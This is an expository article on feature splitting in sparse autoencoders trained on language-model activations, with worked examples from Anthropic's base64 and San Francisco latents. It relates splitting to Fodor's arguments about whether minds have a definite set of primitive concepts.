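# Feature Splitting in Sparse Autoencoders and Whether a Neural Network Has a Definite Set of Primitive Concepts

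## Sparse autoencoders and how their features split

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long list, so that a person can try to say what each feature stands for. Researchers fix the length of the list before training. If they train a second SAE with a longer list on the same activity, some features that covered a broad topic on the short list appear on the long one as several features with narrower topics. This is called feature splitting, and it makes it harder to decide which parts of a network to study. It also bears on whether a system that has concepts has a definite set of basic ones from which it makes the others, a question in the philosophy of mind.

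Most of the larger networks in this research are language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The state of a layer at each token is a list of numbers, called its activations. One can also treat the list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately, each number is the output of one artificial neuron.

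### Why single neurons are poor units

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the individual neuron a poorer unit of study than researchers first hoped. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, a network that classifies images, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. An observer can infer rather little about the input from the fact that one of them is active, and the properties of interest are spread across many neurons.

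The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the word for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is a property that the network supposedly represents, such as "this text is in French". An n-dimensional space can hold at most n directions at right angles to each other. If a network gives each of more than n features its own direction, some directions must overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up a little of others. This interference does little harm when the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together. Small networks trained on artificial sparse data do store more features than they have dimensions. It is less certain that large trained models do so, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists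 superposition among the field's hypotheses.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition by themselves. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network could keep all its feature directions at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues found another way polysemantic neurons can arise when they tried to build a network whose neurons each represented one feature. They forced the neurons to fire one at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A toy example explains the result. A network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, which never occur together and are each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly in that case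 and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. This persuaded the team to leave the network as it was and look for its features afterwards, among directions that need not be neurons.

### How an SAE works

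Let x be the activation vector, with n entries. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns x into a longer vector f(x) with m entries, and the decoder turns f(x) back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned numbers, b_enc and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the m entries of f(x) belongs to one latent, the unit that an SAE learns. A latent has a rule, set by the encoder, for when it is active and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which is a column of W_dec. The reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each weighted by how strongly its latent is active, plus the offset b. Researchers usually set m, called the dictionary size or width, well above n.

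Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty S, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Ideally S would be the number of active latents, called L0. But training works by small adjustments, which don't change a count, so the early SAEs used the sum of the activation strengths instead, called L1. This penalty pushes the strengths down even when the right latents are active. Training could also lower it without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at length one. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input.

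Such a code can use only a small fraction of the available latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an older language model from OpenAI. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents, but in each one the average number active at a token was between 35 and 44. Although the largest SAE had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, it did not use many more per token.

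Latents can be easier to interpret than neurons, as one latent for Arabic script in the Anthropic study shows. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent fires. The latent's decoder direction has noticeable weight on 27 neurons. The team checked the 20 inputs that activated each neuron most strongly and found Arabic for only one neuron, in a single example. In a broader comparison, a team member scored neurons and latents for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. The sample was small, with 162 neurons and latents in total, and the judge was not independent, but tests with a language model as judge also favoured the latents.

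A feature, if there are such things, belongs to the network under study, while a latent belongs to the SAE and may match a feature, part of one, or nothing in particular. The Anthropic report uses "feature" for both. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) developed the method at about the same time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they used one symbol for the network's unknown features and another for the entries of the learned dictionary, and hoped that training would bring the entries close to the features. Whether it does is an open question in each case, which is why Shi and colleagues use the word "latent". One dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are live, meaning that they fire at all, but neither figure should be mistaken for the number of features in the model.

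### One base64 latent becomes three

Anthropic published the first account of splitting in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied about the simplest language model that nobody could explain, a one-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) whose MLP has 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a standard text collection, and recorded the neurons' activations. They then trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion of these activation vectors, from 512 latents (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). In the main series, they kept the weight on the sparsity penalty fixed as the size grew, so differences between those SAEs do not come from changing that weight.

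The clearest example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data in 64 printable characters (upper- and lowercase letters, digits, + and /). It appears in text where someone has embedded a file. The dictionary with 512 latents has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, which together seem to fire on the same tokens. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more.

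Two of the three were easy to describe. One fires mainly on letters within base64 strings and the other mainly on digits. They raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives far less weight to further digits. The likely reason is tokenization. Two consecutive digits, such as 8 and 9, would normally have been merged into the single token "89", so the token after a single-digit token will not start with a digit. A network that has learned this very odd regularity in the data predicts base64 slightly better.

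The remaining latent fired on only some base64 strings, and the team could not at first see a pattern. It responded particularly strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. That suggested that the latent might respond to base64 that encodes text in ASCII, the common code for English letters and punctuation, rather than an image or some other binary file. To check, the researchers had to decode the strings. Base64 turns every three bytes of the original into a block of four characters, so a passage that begins in the middle of a block decodes to nonsense. They therefore looked in each passage for the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. The passages that activated this latent most strongly contained stretches that decode to readable text, while the strongest passages for the letter latent and the digit latent contained none.

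Nobody had been looking for this distinction. The evidence for the ASCII interpretation comes from the examples that activate the latent most strongly, and a description that fits those can fail on weaker ones. The evidence for the digit latent is somewhat better because the difference also appears in the predictions.

Features other than base64 also split. In the smallest dictionary, one latent fires on the word "the" in mathematical writing and raises the probability of general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has separate latents for "the" in different fields. One for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology raises that of "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory raises that of "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". A still larger dictionary has more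 than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Cunningham and colleagues, working with a different model, found separate latents for the apostrophe in "we'll" and the apostrophe in "don't". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls feature splitting a well-known issue for methods that build dictionaries from activations.

### Why a longer list favours narrower latents

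A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the extra capacity goes to narrower latents. Suppose the activation vector is c + e for a letter in base64 and c − e for a digit, where c is the component they share and e, which is orthogonal to c, distinguishes them. Let c have length 4 and e length 3, and use an L1 penalty with λ = 1.

| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error | L1 penalty | Total |
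|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent along c | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| The broad latent, plus one correction for letters and one for digits | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |
| One latent along c + e and one along c − e | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A broad base64 latent is a sensible choice when the autoencoder has room for only one, but two narrow ones are better when it has room for two. The narrow pair is even better than three latents, where a general base64 latent remains and the others add detail. Most people would call the three-latent arrangement natural, though, because a digit in base64 is still base64.

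Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that in a dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, no latent can be active only when some other latent is active. A "digit in base64" latent beneath a general "base64" latent breaks this condition, so the training objective itself favours dictionaries without such a hierarchy. The theorem applies to ideal solutions, which trained SAEs only approximate. Even so, if the general base64 latent disappears from a larger dictionary, that does not show that the network has no general representation of base64, because this kind of splitting would occur whether it had one or not.

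The letters and digits in the example have different activation vectors independently of the SAE, so we can't conclude that the narrow latents are merely products of the penalty. The objective determines how the list of latents divides up that difference.

### Splitting and merging

If splitting were the only change as dictionaries grew, their latents would form a tree. Each narrow latent would come from one broad latent, and merging the narrow latents that share a source would recover the smaller dictionary. Dictionary size would then determine only how much detail is shown.

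Bricken and colleagues traced three latents for technical writing from their smallest dictionary into the larger ones and found a pattern "more complex than a tree", in which latents at one size could both split and merge to form the latents at the next. For each pair of latents from different dictionaries, they compared the activations on the tokens where the first fires, then on the tokens where the second fires, and linked the pair if the higher of the two similarities exceeded about 0.4. They chose this cut-off to keep the diagram readable, and a stricter one would have removed some of the links. But Leask and colleagues later saw the same pattern in GPT-2 Small using a different measure, the angle between decoder directions. Some latents in their larger dictionaries lie close to several latents in a smaller one, while others lie close to none. For example, their dictionary with 1,536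 latents has one for the phrase "make sure" that resembles nothing in the dictionary with 768.

The comparison with a map fails when latents merge. A latent that combines two from a smaller dictionary is not a finer version of either, and grouping the larger dictionary's latents will not generally recover the smaller dictionary. The dictionaries overlap a good deal, but they divide the same activity differently, and the researcher's choice of size determines which one appears.

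Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that nobody can learn a primitive concept, meaning one that is not made up of other concepts in the same mind. His argument assumes that certain concepts are the primitive ones. In a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, base64 corresponds to one latent, three, or many, depending on the dictionary. If a network's list of units changes with the dictionary, it is unclear which units are its primitives. One view, conjectured by the Anthropic team, is that there is a finest set of features, which ever larger dictionaries approach. Another is that the narrow latents are combinations of simpler features, which are the primitives. A third is that no single list is right, and the choice of dictionary depends on what the analyst wants to find out.

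## Fodor's argument and what it means by a primitive concept

Fodor gave at least three versions of his argument against concept learning between 1975 and 2008, and not all of them depend on a list of primitive concepts. If feature splitting meant that a network had no definite list, that would weaken some versions much more than others.

Fodor used "concept" to mean a mental representation that is smaller than a whole thought and that a mind uses to build thoughts. Someone who has the concept CHOCOLATE (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) can think about chocolate, want some and go and get it. HUGE PILE OF CHOCOLATE seems to consist of simpler concepts, but it is not obvious that CHOCOLATE does. Most of the dispute is about lexical concepts, those that a language expresses with a single word.

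### The argument step by step

*Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) describes the sort of experiment that Fodor used as an illustration. An experimenter shows someone cards with coloured shapes on them, asks which ones are "flurg", and says after each answer whether it was right. The subject may first guess that flurg things are circles, drop that guess when a red circle turns out not to be flurg, and eventually settle on the green things. She has learned what "flurg" means, but she could not have made the right guess, or noticed that the cards supported it, unless she already had the concept GREEN.

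The general argument runs as follows:

1. Learning a concept consists in forming hypotheses about what falls under it and confirming one of them from experience.
2. To form the right hypothesis, the learner must express the content of the concept that she is to learn.
3. If she does not have the concept yet, she can express its content only by combining other concepts.
4. No combination of other concepts expresses the content of a primitive concept.
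5. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.

Fodor's argument does not seem to apply to complex concepts. Suppose that flurg things are those that are green or square. The subject can record that one flurg card is green and that another is square, and then combine GREEN and SQUARE. She did not need the combined concept to collect the evidence for it.

The premise that learning is hypothesis testing depends on a distinction between learning a concept and acquiring it in some other way. A person could conceivably acquire a new concept through a blow to the head, a pill or brain surgery. Fodor did not count this as learning, because a blow to the head provides no evidence about what the concept applies to, whereas meeting cows provides evidence about what COW applies to. He thought that experience could serve as evidence in this way only through hypothesis testing.

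Fodor's critics have found many kinds of learning that do not involve testing hypotheses. People learn to avoid a food after one bad experience with it, and they learn to swing a golf club. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, add that someone who sees a black swan for the first time can form the concept BLACK SWAN without testing anything. These cases count against Fodor's premise, but they weaken his argument less than they might seem to, because food aversions and golf swings are not concepts, and the person who sees the swan combines two concepts she already has. Laurence and Margolis (2002) also showed that Fodor could leave hypothesis testing out of the argument. He could say instead that, miracles aside, a mind either builds a concept from primitives or has it innately, and the difficulty about primitive concepts would remain.

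### 1975: no gain in expressive power

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor mainly defended the idea that minds compute in an inner language. He also argued that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than the one they already have. A language's expressive power is the range of contents it can express by combining its primitives.

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, explain the point with a model of how children learn words. The model starts with primitives such as CAUSE, GO and UP, and can combine them into new meanings:

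LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP))

A child who works out that "x lifts y" means "x causes y to go up" has changed her beliefs about which combination of her primitives fits the word, but not the set of combinations they allow, called their compositional closure. If the meaning of "lift" had been outside that set, she could not have considered it as a hypothesis. Either way, her expressive power stays the same. Rule and Piantadosi compare this with the programming language Python, in which no program, however long, can expand what the language is able to express.

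Fodor calls what the child does belief fixation. In 1975 he was unclear about whether it might also be concept learning when the right hypothesis is a new combination of existing concepts. Cain says in *50,000 Innate Concepts* that Fodor "flirted" with this idea. BACHELOR is neither the concept MAN nor the concept UNMARRIED, so someone who builds it from the two seems to gain a concept she did not have.

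It is also debatable how much the 1975 book says about which concepts are primitive. When Fodor summarised the book's argument at a symposium in 2005, his last step was that most concepts are primitive (transcript in Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*). Rule and Piantadosi find only a forerunner of that claim in the book and date the full case for it to 1981.

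The conclusion about expressive power does not depend on the claim or on there being a single correct list of primitives. In elementary logic, for example, whatever one can say with "and", "or" and "not", one can also say with just "and" and "not", because "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not A and not B)". One could also keep "or" and drop "and". Minds with either list would have the same expressive power, and Fodor's limit would apply to both. The 1975 conclusion would therefore survive if several lists of units described a network equally well, provided that they all generated the same contents. SAE dictionaries of different sizes might not meet this condition. A single latent for base64 does not distinguish letters from digits, so the smaller dictionary would need other latents that do.

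### 1981: most lexical concepts are primitive

In *The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy* (1981), Fodor reached the much more startling conclusion that nearly all lexical concepts are innate. He began from a claim he thought empiricists and nativists both accepted, that nobody learns primitive concepts. Empiricists in the tradition of Hume hold that the primitives are few and come from the senses, and that people build TRIANGLE, HOUSE, GRANDMOTHER and ELECTRON from them. Fodor now allowed that people could learn complex concepts. A new combination might at first be available only as a hypothesis, and become available to memory and reasoning once the learner had confirmed it. That left empiricists and nativists disagreeing about whether ordinary lexical concepts are complex.

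Fodor thought that they are not, because attempts to define them fail. His best-known example is the verb "paint". It can't just mean covering something with paint, because a paint factory that explodes and covers the spectators has not painted them. The definition must therefore require an agent. The agent must also act intentionally, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes has not painted them. Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but according to Fodor he was painting a picture on the ceiling and not painting the ceiling. This suggests that covering the surface must be the agent's main intention. But when Michelangelo dipped his brush, his main intention was to cover its tip with paint, and he was not painting his brush. Fodor stopped there, without having defined the verb, even though he had allowed every definition to use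 the noun "paint".

Many psychologists had already replaced definitions with prototypes, which describe a typical instance of a concept. Fodor replied that prototypes do not combine the way concepts do. The typical pet is something like a dog and the typical fish is something like a trout, but the typical pet fish is a goldfish. Some complex concepts have no prototype at all, such as the concept of a grandmother most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists, even though there may be a typical grandmother.

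If lexical concepts have no parts and nobody can learn a concept without parts, the innate stock must be enormous. Laurence and Margolis cite an estimate that an ordinary adult knows at least 60,000 words. The stock would also have to cover the words of every other language and words for things that nobody has invented yet. Fodor meant that the right experience triggers a concept such as CARBURETOR, making it available without being evidence for anything, and not that newborns think about carburettors. He ended the essay by admitting that he was not convinced. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated carburettors. This is a good reason to doubt the conclusion, but Laurence and Margolis point out that he does not show where the argument goes wrong.

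The argument from definitions is weaker than it looks, even though many definitions have failed. Laurence and Margolis note that if it sounds odd to say that Michelangelo painted his brush, the oddness could come from the conventions of conversation rather than the meaning of the verb. Even if every definition fails, it follows only that lexical concepts do not reduce to other lexical concepts. They could still have parts that no language has a word for.

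This version depends on a definite list of primitives, because the list determines which concepts people can learn. A child can learn PAINT if it has parts, but otherwise must have it innately. If two lists described the same mind equally well, and PAINT was a primitive on one and a combination on the other, there would be no answer to whether PAINT is innate. Fodor did not consider this possibility. He assumed that lexical concepts either have parts or do not, and that one could tell which from the evidence about definitions.

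### 2008: complex concepts too

In a 1998 book, Fodor gave up the thesis that nearly all lexical concepts are innate. Cowie (1998), in *Mad Dog Nativism*, wrote that Fodor's arguments that people cannot learn these concepts were still unanswered, and found it puzzling that hardly anyone had challenged the thesis in more than twenty years. Ten years later, in *LOT 2*, Fodor strengthened his claim about learning. He called the assumption that everyday concepts are mostly primitive "superfluous" and said that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

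He had already presented the new argument at the 2005 symposium, with BACHELOR as his example. If BACHELOR is the concept of an unmarried man, then to learn it someone must confirm the hypothesis that it applies to unmarried men, which requires thinking about the property of being an unmarried man. But anyone who can think about that property already has the concept BACHELOR. So she cannot learn it, even though it has a definition.

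The new premise is that being able to think about something as a C is enough to have the concept C. Fodor expected resistance from psychologists who equate having a concept with a skill, usually the ability to sort things that fall under it from things that do not. He answered that people sort things by thinking about which are Cs, and that they can think about many things they cannot sort. Rule and Piantadosi complain that he never explains what counts as thinking of something. This matters because in 1981 he had allowed that a combination could figure in a hypothesis before the rest of the mind could use it, whereas on the new premise a learner who can entertain the hypothesis already has the concept.

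This argument does not depend on which concepts are primitive. Fodor's other example in *LOT 2* is GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, which has parts, and he treats it the same way as GREEN. He could accept any list of primitives, or agree that there is no correct list, without changing a premise.

Margolis and Laurence think the argument fails for complex concepts. They imagine a dancer who has missed the class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant and tries to work out its eight moves by watching the others. She forms a description of the sequence and corrects it as she keeps watching, until only one move is missing. On the last viewing she realises that the dancers "cast up" just before the final turn. She is now certain of the whole sequence, and only then puts it together in her mind. She had all the evidence before she had the complete concept, so she did not need the concept to learn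 it.

If the dancer is less sure and watches again to check, she does form the concept before she has finished confirming it. Margolis and Laurence reply that learning can take time, and that acquiring the concept may be one stage and confirming that it fits the dance a later one. This seems right, and it leaves Fodor with little reason to call learning complex concepts impossible.

But the dancer succeeds because she already has concepts for the separate moves. The example does not help with primitive concepts, which have no parts and which Margolis and Laurence discuss separately. So this reply to Fodor's 2008 argument again requires a list of primitive concepts, although the argument itself does not.

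The other change in *LOT 2* is that "unlearned" no longer implies "innate". Fodor proposed that people acquire a concept in two stages. First they use ordinary induction to learn a stereotype, for example of what dogs are usually like. Then the brain "locks" on to the property of being a dog. *LOT 2* assigns the first stage to psychology and the second to neurology. The stereotype is not yet a concept, and the process that produces the concept is not rational, so the person acquires DOG without learning it. Fodor could therefore accept that there may be no innate concepts.

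Fodor says very little about how the second stage would work. He also makes the doubtful assumption that any process other than hypothesis testing is brutely causal, like a blow to the head. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with him that people do not usually acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but argues that the experience that leads to a concept is not arbitrary and that the mind processes that experience.

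### Five meanings of "primitive"

The debate is harder to follow because "primitive" has more than one meaning. Rule and Piantadosi list several in a footnote. They call an item primitive if it has no internal structure made up of items of the same kind, so a primitive concept has no other concepts as parts. They also say that such a concept is not defined in terms of other concepts in the same mind, and they seem to treat the two definitions as equivalent.

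A concept can have no parts and still be definable. Suppose a mind has separate symbols for AND, OR and NOT. The symbol for OR has no parts, but the mind could define OR using AND and NOT, as in the example from logic above. OR is therefore primitive if the word means "without structure", but not if it means "indefinable". The same could be true of BACHELOR. It can be defined as UNMARRIED MAN, but a person who thinks about bachelors may not have the concept UNMARRIED in mind.

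Fodor's 1981 argument goes in the opposite direction, from a concept's lack of a definition to its lack of structure. This inference is safer, since a concept composed of other concepts should be definable in terms of them. But a concept may be definable in terms of the mind's other concepts even if philosophers cannot put that definition into English.

In discussions of expressive power, a primitive is often a concept that lets the mind express something new when it is added. Whether a concept does this depends on which concepts the mind already has. Suppose the small mind starts with SMALL, RED and NOT. If it acquires AND, it can express new contents such as "small and red", and acquiring OR later adds nothing further. If it acquires OR first, AND is the one that adds nothing. The mind ends up with the same concepts either way, so we could not tell from the finished system which of the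 two had increased its power. This is one reason to keep the 1975 argument, which is about gains in expressive power, separate from the 1981 argument, which is about structure.

The philosopher Richard Samuels uses "primitive" in another sense, to mean something basic to psychology that another science may still be able to analyse. The concept RED might have no parts that a psychologist would recognise, even though a neuroscientist could explain in detail how the brain produces it. Several replies to Fodor depend on this possibility. For example, Rule and Piantadosi describe a proposal by David Landy and Robert Goldstone that people construct new primitive concepts from perceptual elements that are not themselves concepts. Defenders of Fodor can answer that the learner must still be able to represent the possible constructions in advance. But if that is all they mean, they are now claiming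 only that the ingredients of concepts are innate.

Finally, researchers who write programs that build their own libraries of useful routines call any named item in the library a primitive, however complicated it is inside. Once such a program has named the combination for LIFT, it can use LIFT as a single piece in larger combinations. Primitives of this kind are easy to learn, and Rule and Piantadosi's case against nativism relies partly on them. A latent in an SAE dictionary is somewhat similar, since it is one entry in a list and the decoder can reuse it. But the list belongs to the SAE, so being a single entry in it does not show that a latent has no parts in the network.

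### What a reply to Fodor has to explain

Laurence and Margolis argue that a good reply to Fodor must explain how someone can acquire a new primitive concept. Linguists who find hidden structure in word meanings may avoid the conclusion that CARBURETOR is innate, but they still accept that learning only recombines an innate stock of concepts. Laurence and Margolis propose starting from a theory of what gives a concept its content, then asking how a mind could come to satisfy it. They illustrate this with Fodor's own theory, without insisting that it is right. On that theory, DOG is about dogs because a lawlike connection links dogs to occurrences of DOG in the mind. A cat on a dark night may also trigger DOG, but only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if cats didn't. Something has to sustain the connection with dogs, and it could be information about how dogs look and behave.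 A child can learn this information, and it need not be part of the concept, so she could acquire a new concept that has no parts. Laurence and Margolis also warn that connectionist models, which represent the mind as a neural network, have no special advantage here. Some of these models build concepts out of "microfeatures", and Fodor's objections to definitions and prototypes apply to them as well.

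## The view that there is one finest set of features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which they also called the "true features". Many of these features come in families whose members have similar directions in activation space. A dictionary with too few latents can't give each member its own, so it covers the family with one or two less specific latents. On this view, the single base64 latent in the smallest dictionary combines several base64 features, and splitting occurs because a larger dictionary has enough latents to represent them separately.

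### Why the features would lie close together

The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested a different arrangement, in which interference pushes feature directions apart until they are spread fairly evenly. Interference does harm when the network confuses two features and makes the wrong prediction, but confusing them does little harm if the right prediction is almost the same for both.

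For example, a network might have several features for full stops in different contexts, all of which raise the probability of a token that begins with a space and a capital letter. A feature's direction determines its effect on the rest of the network, so features with similar effects should have similar directions. The network can then pack them closely together and still use the small differences between them to adjust its predictions.

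An example with invented numbers shows why a small dictionary would merge such a family of features. Suppose there are ten features, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A single latent along their average direction can reproduce (1 + 9 × 0.9)/10, or 91 per cent, of the squared length of each feature. If the ten features were all at right angles to one another, such a latent would reproduce only 10 per cent. Merging similar features therefore adds much less to an SAE's reconstruction error than merging unrelated ones.

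Bricken and colleagues plotted the decoder directions from three of their dictionaries together in two dimensions, using a method designed to keep neighbouring points close. The latents for base64 formed one tight cluster, and those for Arabic script formed another. The conjecture predicts such clusters, but they would also appear if the narrow latents were combinations that shared a more general part.

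The conjecture also makes the choice of dictionary size less important. If a small dictionary summarises the full set, choosing too small a size loses detail but does not misrepresent the features. A researcher could use broad latents to find out what kinds of things a network represents, and a larger dictionary for the details.

This works only if the dictionaries cover the same concepts, and the merging of latents between sizes already casts some doubt on that. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a further reason for doubt from Claude 3 Sonnet, a later and much larger model. Of 22 safety-related latents in a dictionary with about 1 million entries, it finds related latents for only 7 in a dictionary with 34 million. This is weak evidence because the count depends on one reader's judgement of what is related, but if the smaller dictionary were a summary of the larger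 one, more than a third of the 22 should have related latents there.

### Evidence from next-token predictions

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from the network's predictions. An SAE of this kind learns only to reconstruct activations, without information about the network's output, so the effects of its latents on that output provide a separate check. The check is fairly simple in a one-layer transformer because the MLP is the last layer, which gives each decoder direction a nearly fixed effect on the scores of the possible next tokens.

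The latents for "the" pass this check, because the general mathematical latent and the narrower ones make different next words more likely. The machine-learning latent, for example, makes "dataset" more likely. If the larger dictionary had split one feature arbitrarily, the pieces should make much the same words more likely.

The result shows that the layer responds differently to "the" in different kinds of text, but each response could combine several features. A general feature for "the" and a general feature for machine learning, active together, could also make "dataset" a more likely next word. Intuitively, this arrangement would need fewer features, and Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find so many latents for a particular word in a particular context.

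They suggested that the network keeps separate features for such combinations because they allow sharper predictions. The effects of separate features on the scores add up, so with one feature for "the" and another for physics, the network can only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words that are common in physics. Suppose that changing "a" to "the" multiplies the odds of "group" against "field" by four in algebra but divides them by four in physics. A single feature for "the" changes those odds by the same factor in both subjects, so it must be wrong in at least one, whereas having a separate feature for "the" in each subject allows the network to be right in both.

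This explains why a network might treat a combination specially. But the network could also keep the general features and add a third that corrects the prediction when both are active. An L1 penalty would then favour merging the three into one narrow latent in the SAE, as in the earlier base64 calculation. Bricken and colleagues recognised that their penalty might put too much weight on sparsity, and they claimed only that the network uses combined features to some extent.

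The conjecture also helps explain why some latents in the small dictionaries fire on every instance of a single token and on nothing else. One example is the token for a space and a capital P, which begins many words. An MLP feature for this token would be odd, because the rest of the network can already learn which tokens usually follow a given token. Bricken and colleagues propose that the MLP instead has many features for P in different contexts, which a small dictionary combines into one latent. Larger dictionaries do have several latents for P that fire in different contexts and have different effects on the predictions. However, the team found these by looking through the latents, not with the similarity measure it used to trace the mathematical ones.

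### San Francisco and the London boroughs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven. In the largest, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and further from those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. Splitting therefore occurs in large models as well as one-layer ones. However, some of the new latents, such as a group for earthquakes, do not seem to come from any latent in the smallest dictionary.

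Templeton and colleagues also examined which concepts have their own latent. They gave the model a prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet can name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary.

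The team then compared 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). A dictionary is more likely to have a latent for a concept that appears more often in text, and larger dictionaries include rarer concepts. The chance reaches one half when the concept's frequency is slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so it has roughly an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens. When the team adjusted for the number of live latents, the curves of chance against frequency almost coincided for the three dictionaries. By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

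This fits the idea that the features are already in the network and that larger dictionaries reach the rarer ones. But training should use a limited dictionary for common concepts first whether or not the network has a separate feature for each, because a latent that helps on one token in a million reduces the average loss a thousand times less than one that helps equally on one token in a thousand. A concept without its own latent may also be represented by a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The missing boroughs could be features the dictionary failed to find, or the model could represent them as combinations like this one.

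*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* provides some further support for large dictionaries. It describes an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and reports that larger SAEs generally score better on its measures of latent quality, including how well the latents recover features the researchers expected to find. These scores are a reason to train larger SAEs, but they do not show that the dictionaries are approaching a final list of features.

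### Later support and doubts

Bricken and colleagues had doubts about the conjecture from the start. They noted that a feature might be a feature manifold, which takes a continuous range of values along a curve or surface in activation space, as a feature for colour might. Some manifolds have no unique description as a finite list of directions, so a larger dictionary could keep dividing them into smaller pieces. They suggested that this might be why splitting continued, and that there might then be no "correct number of features". Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Sonnet, but added that this might not be the right way to think about it.

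Anthropic's interpretability team still uses SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes published in June, calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour, but neither defends nor rejects the idea of a finest set. It says that there are too many latents to examine and that many are "boring" because they respond to syntax or particular words. One experiment averages the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. A language model judge preferred the resulting latents as a description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. They were worse for picking out the right turn from a set of ten, with 74 per cent correct against 95 per cent for ordinary latents. This method could produce more useful descriptions whether or not the conjecture is true.

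Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), of Cornell University, give the most developed recent argument for a definite set in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a list of M, that small groups of feature directions never come close to cancelling out, and that the inputs include every combination of K features in sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that any dictionary that has the same M and K and meets the same condition on cancellation must be the same list, possibly in a different order. No dictionary meeting that condition can represent every input with fewer than K latents, and a dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K on some inputs.

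The theorem gives a precise sense in which a network could have one correct list. But it assumes that a sparse list exists, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one might doubt this assumption because the conclusion is so strong. The condition on the inputs matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them. Adding more latents would not solve this problem.

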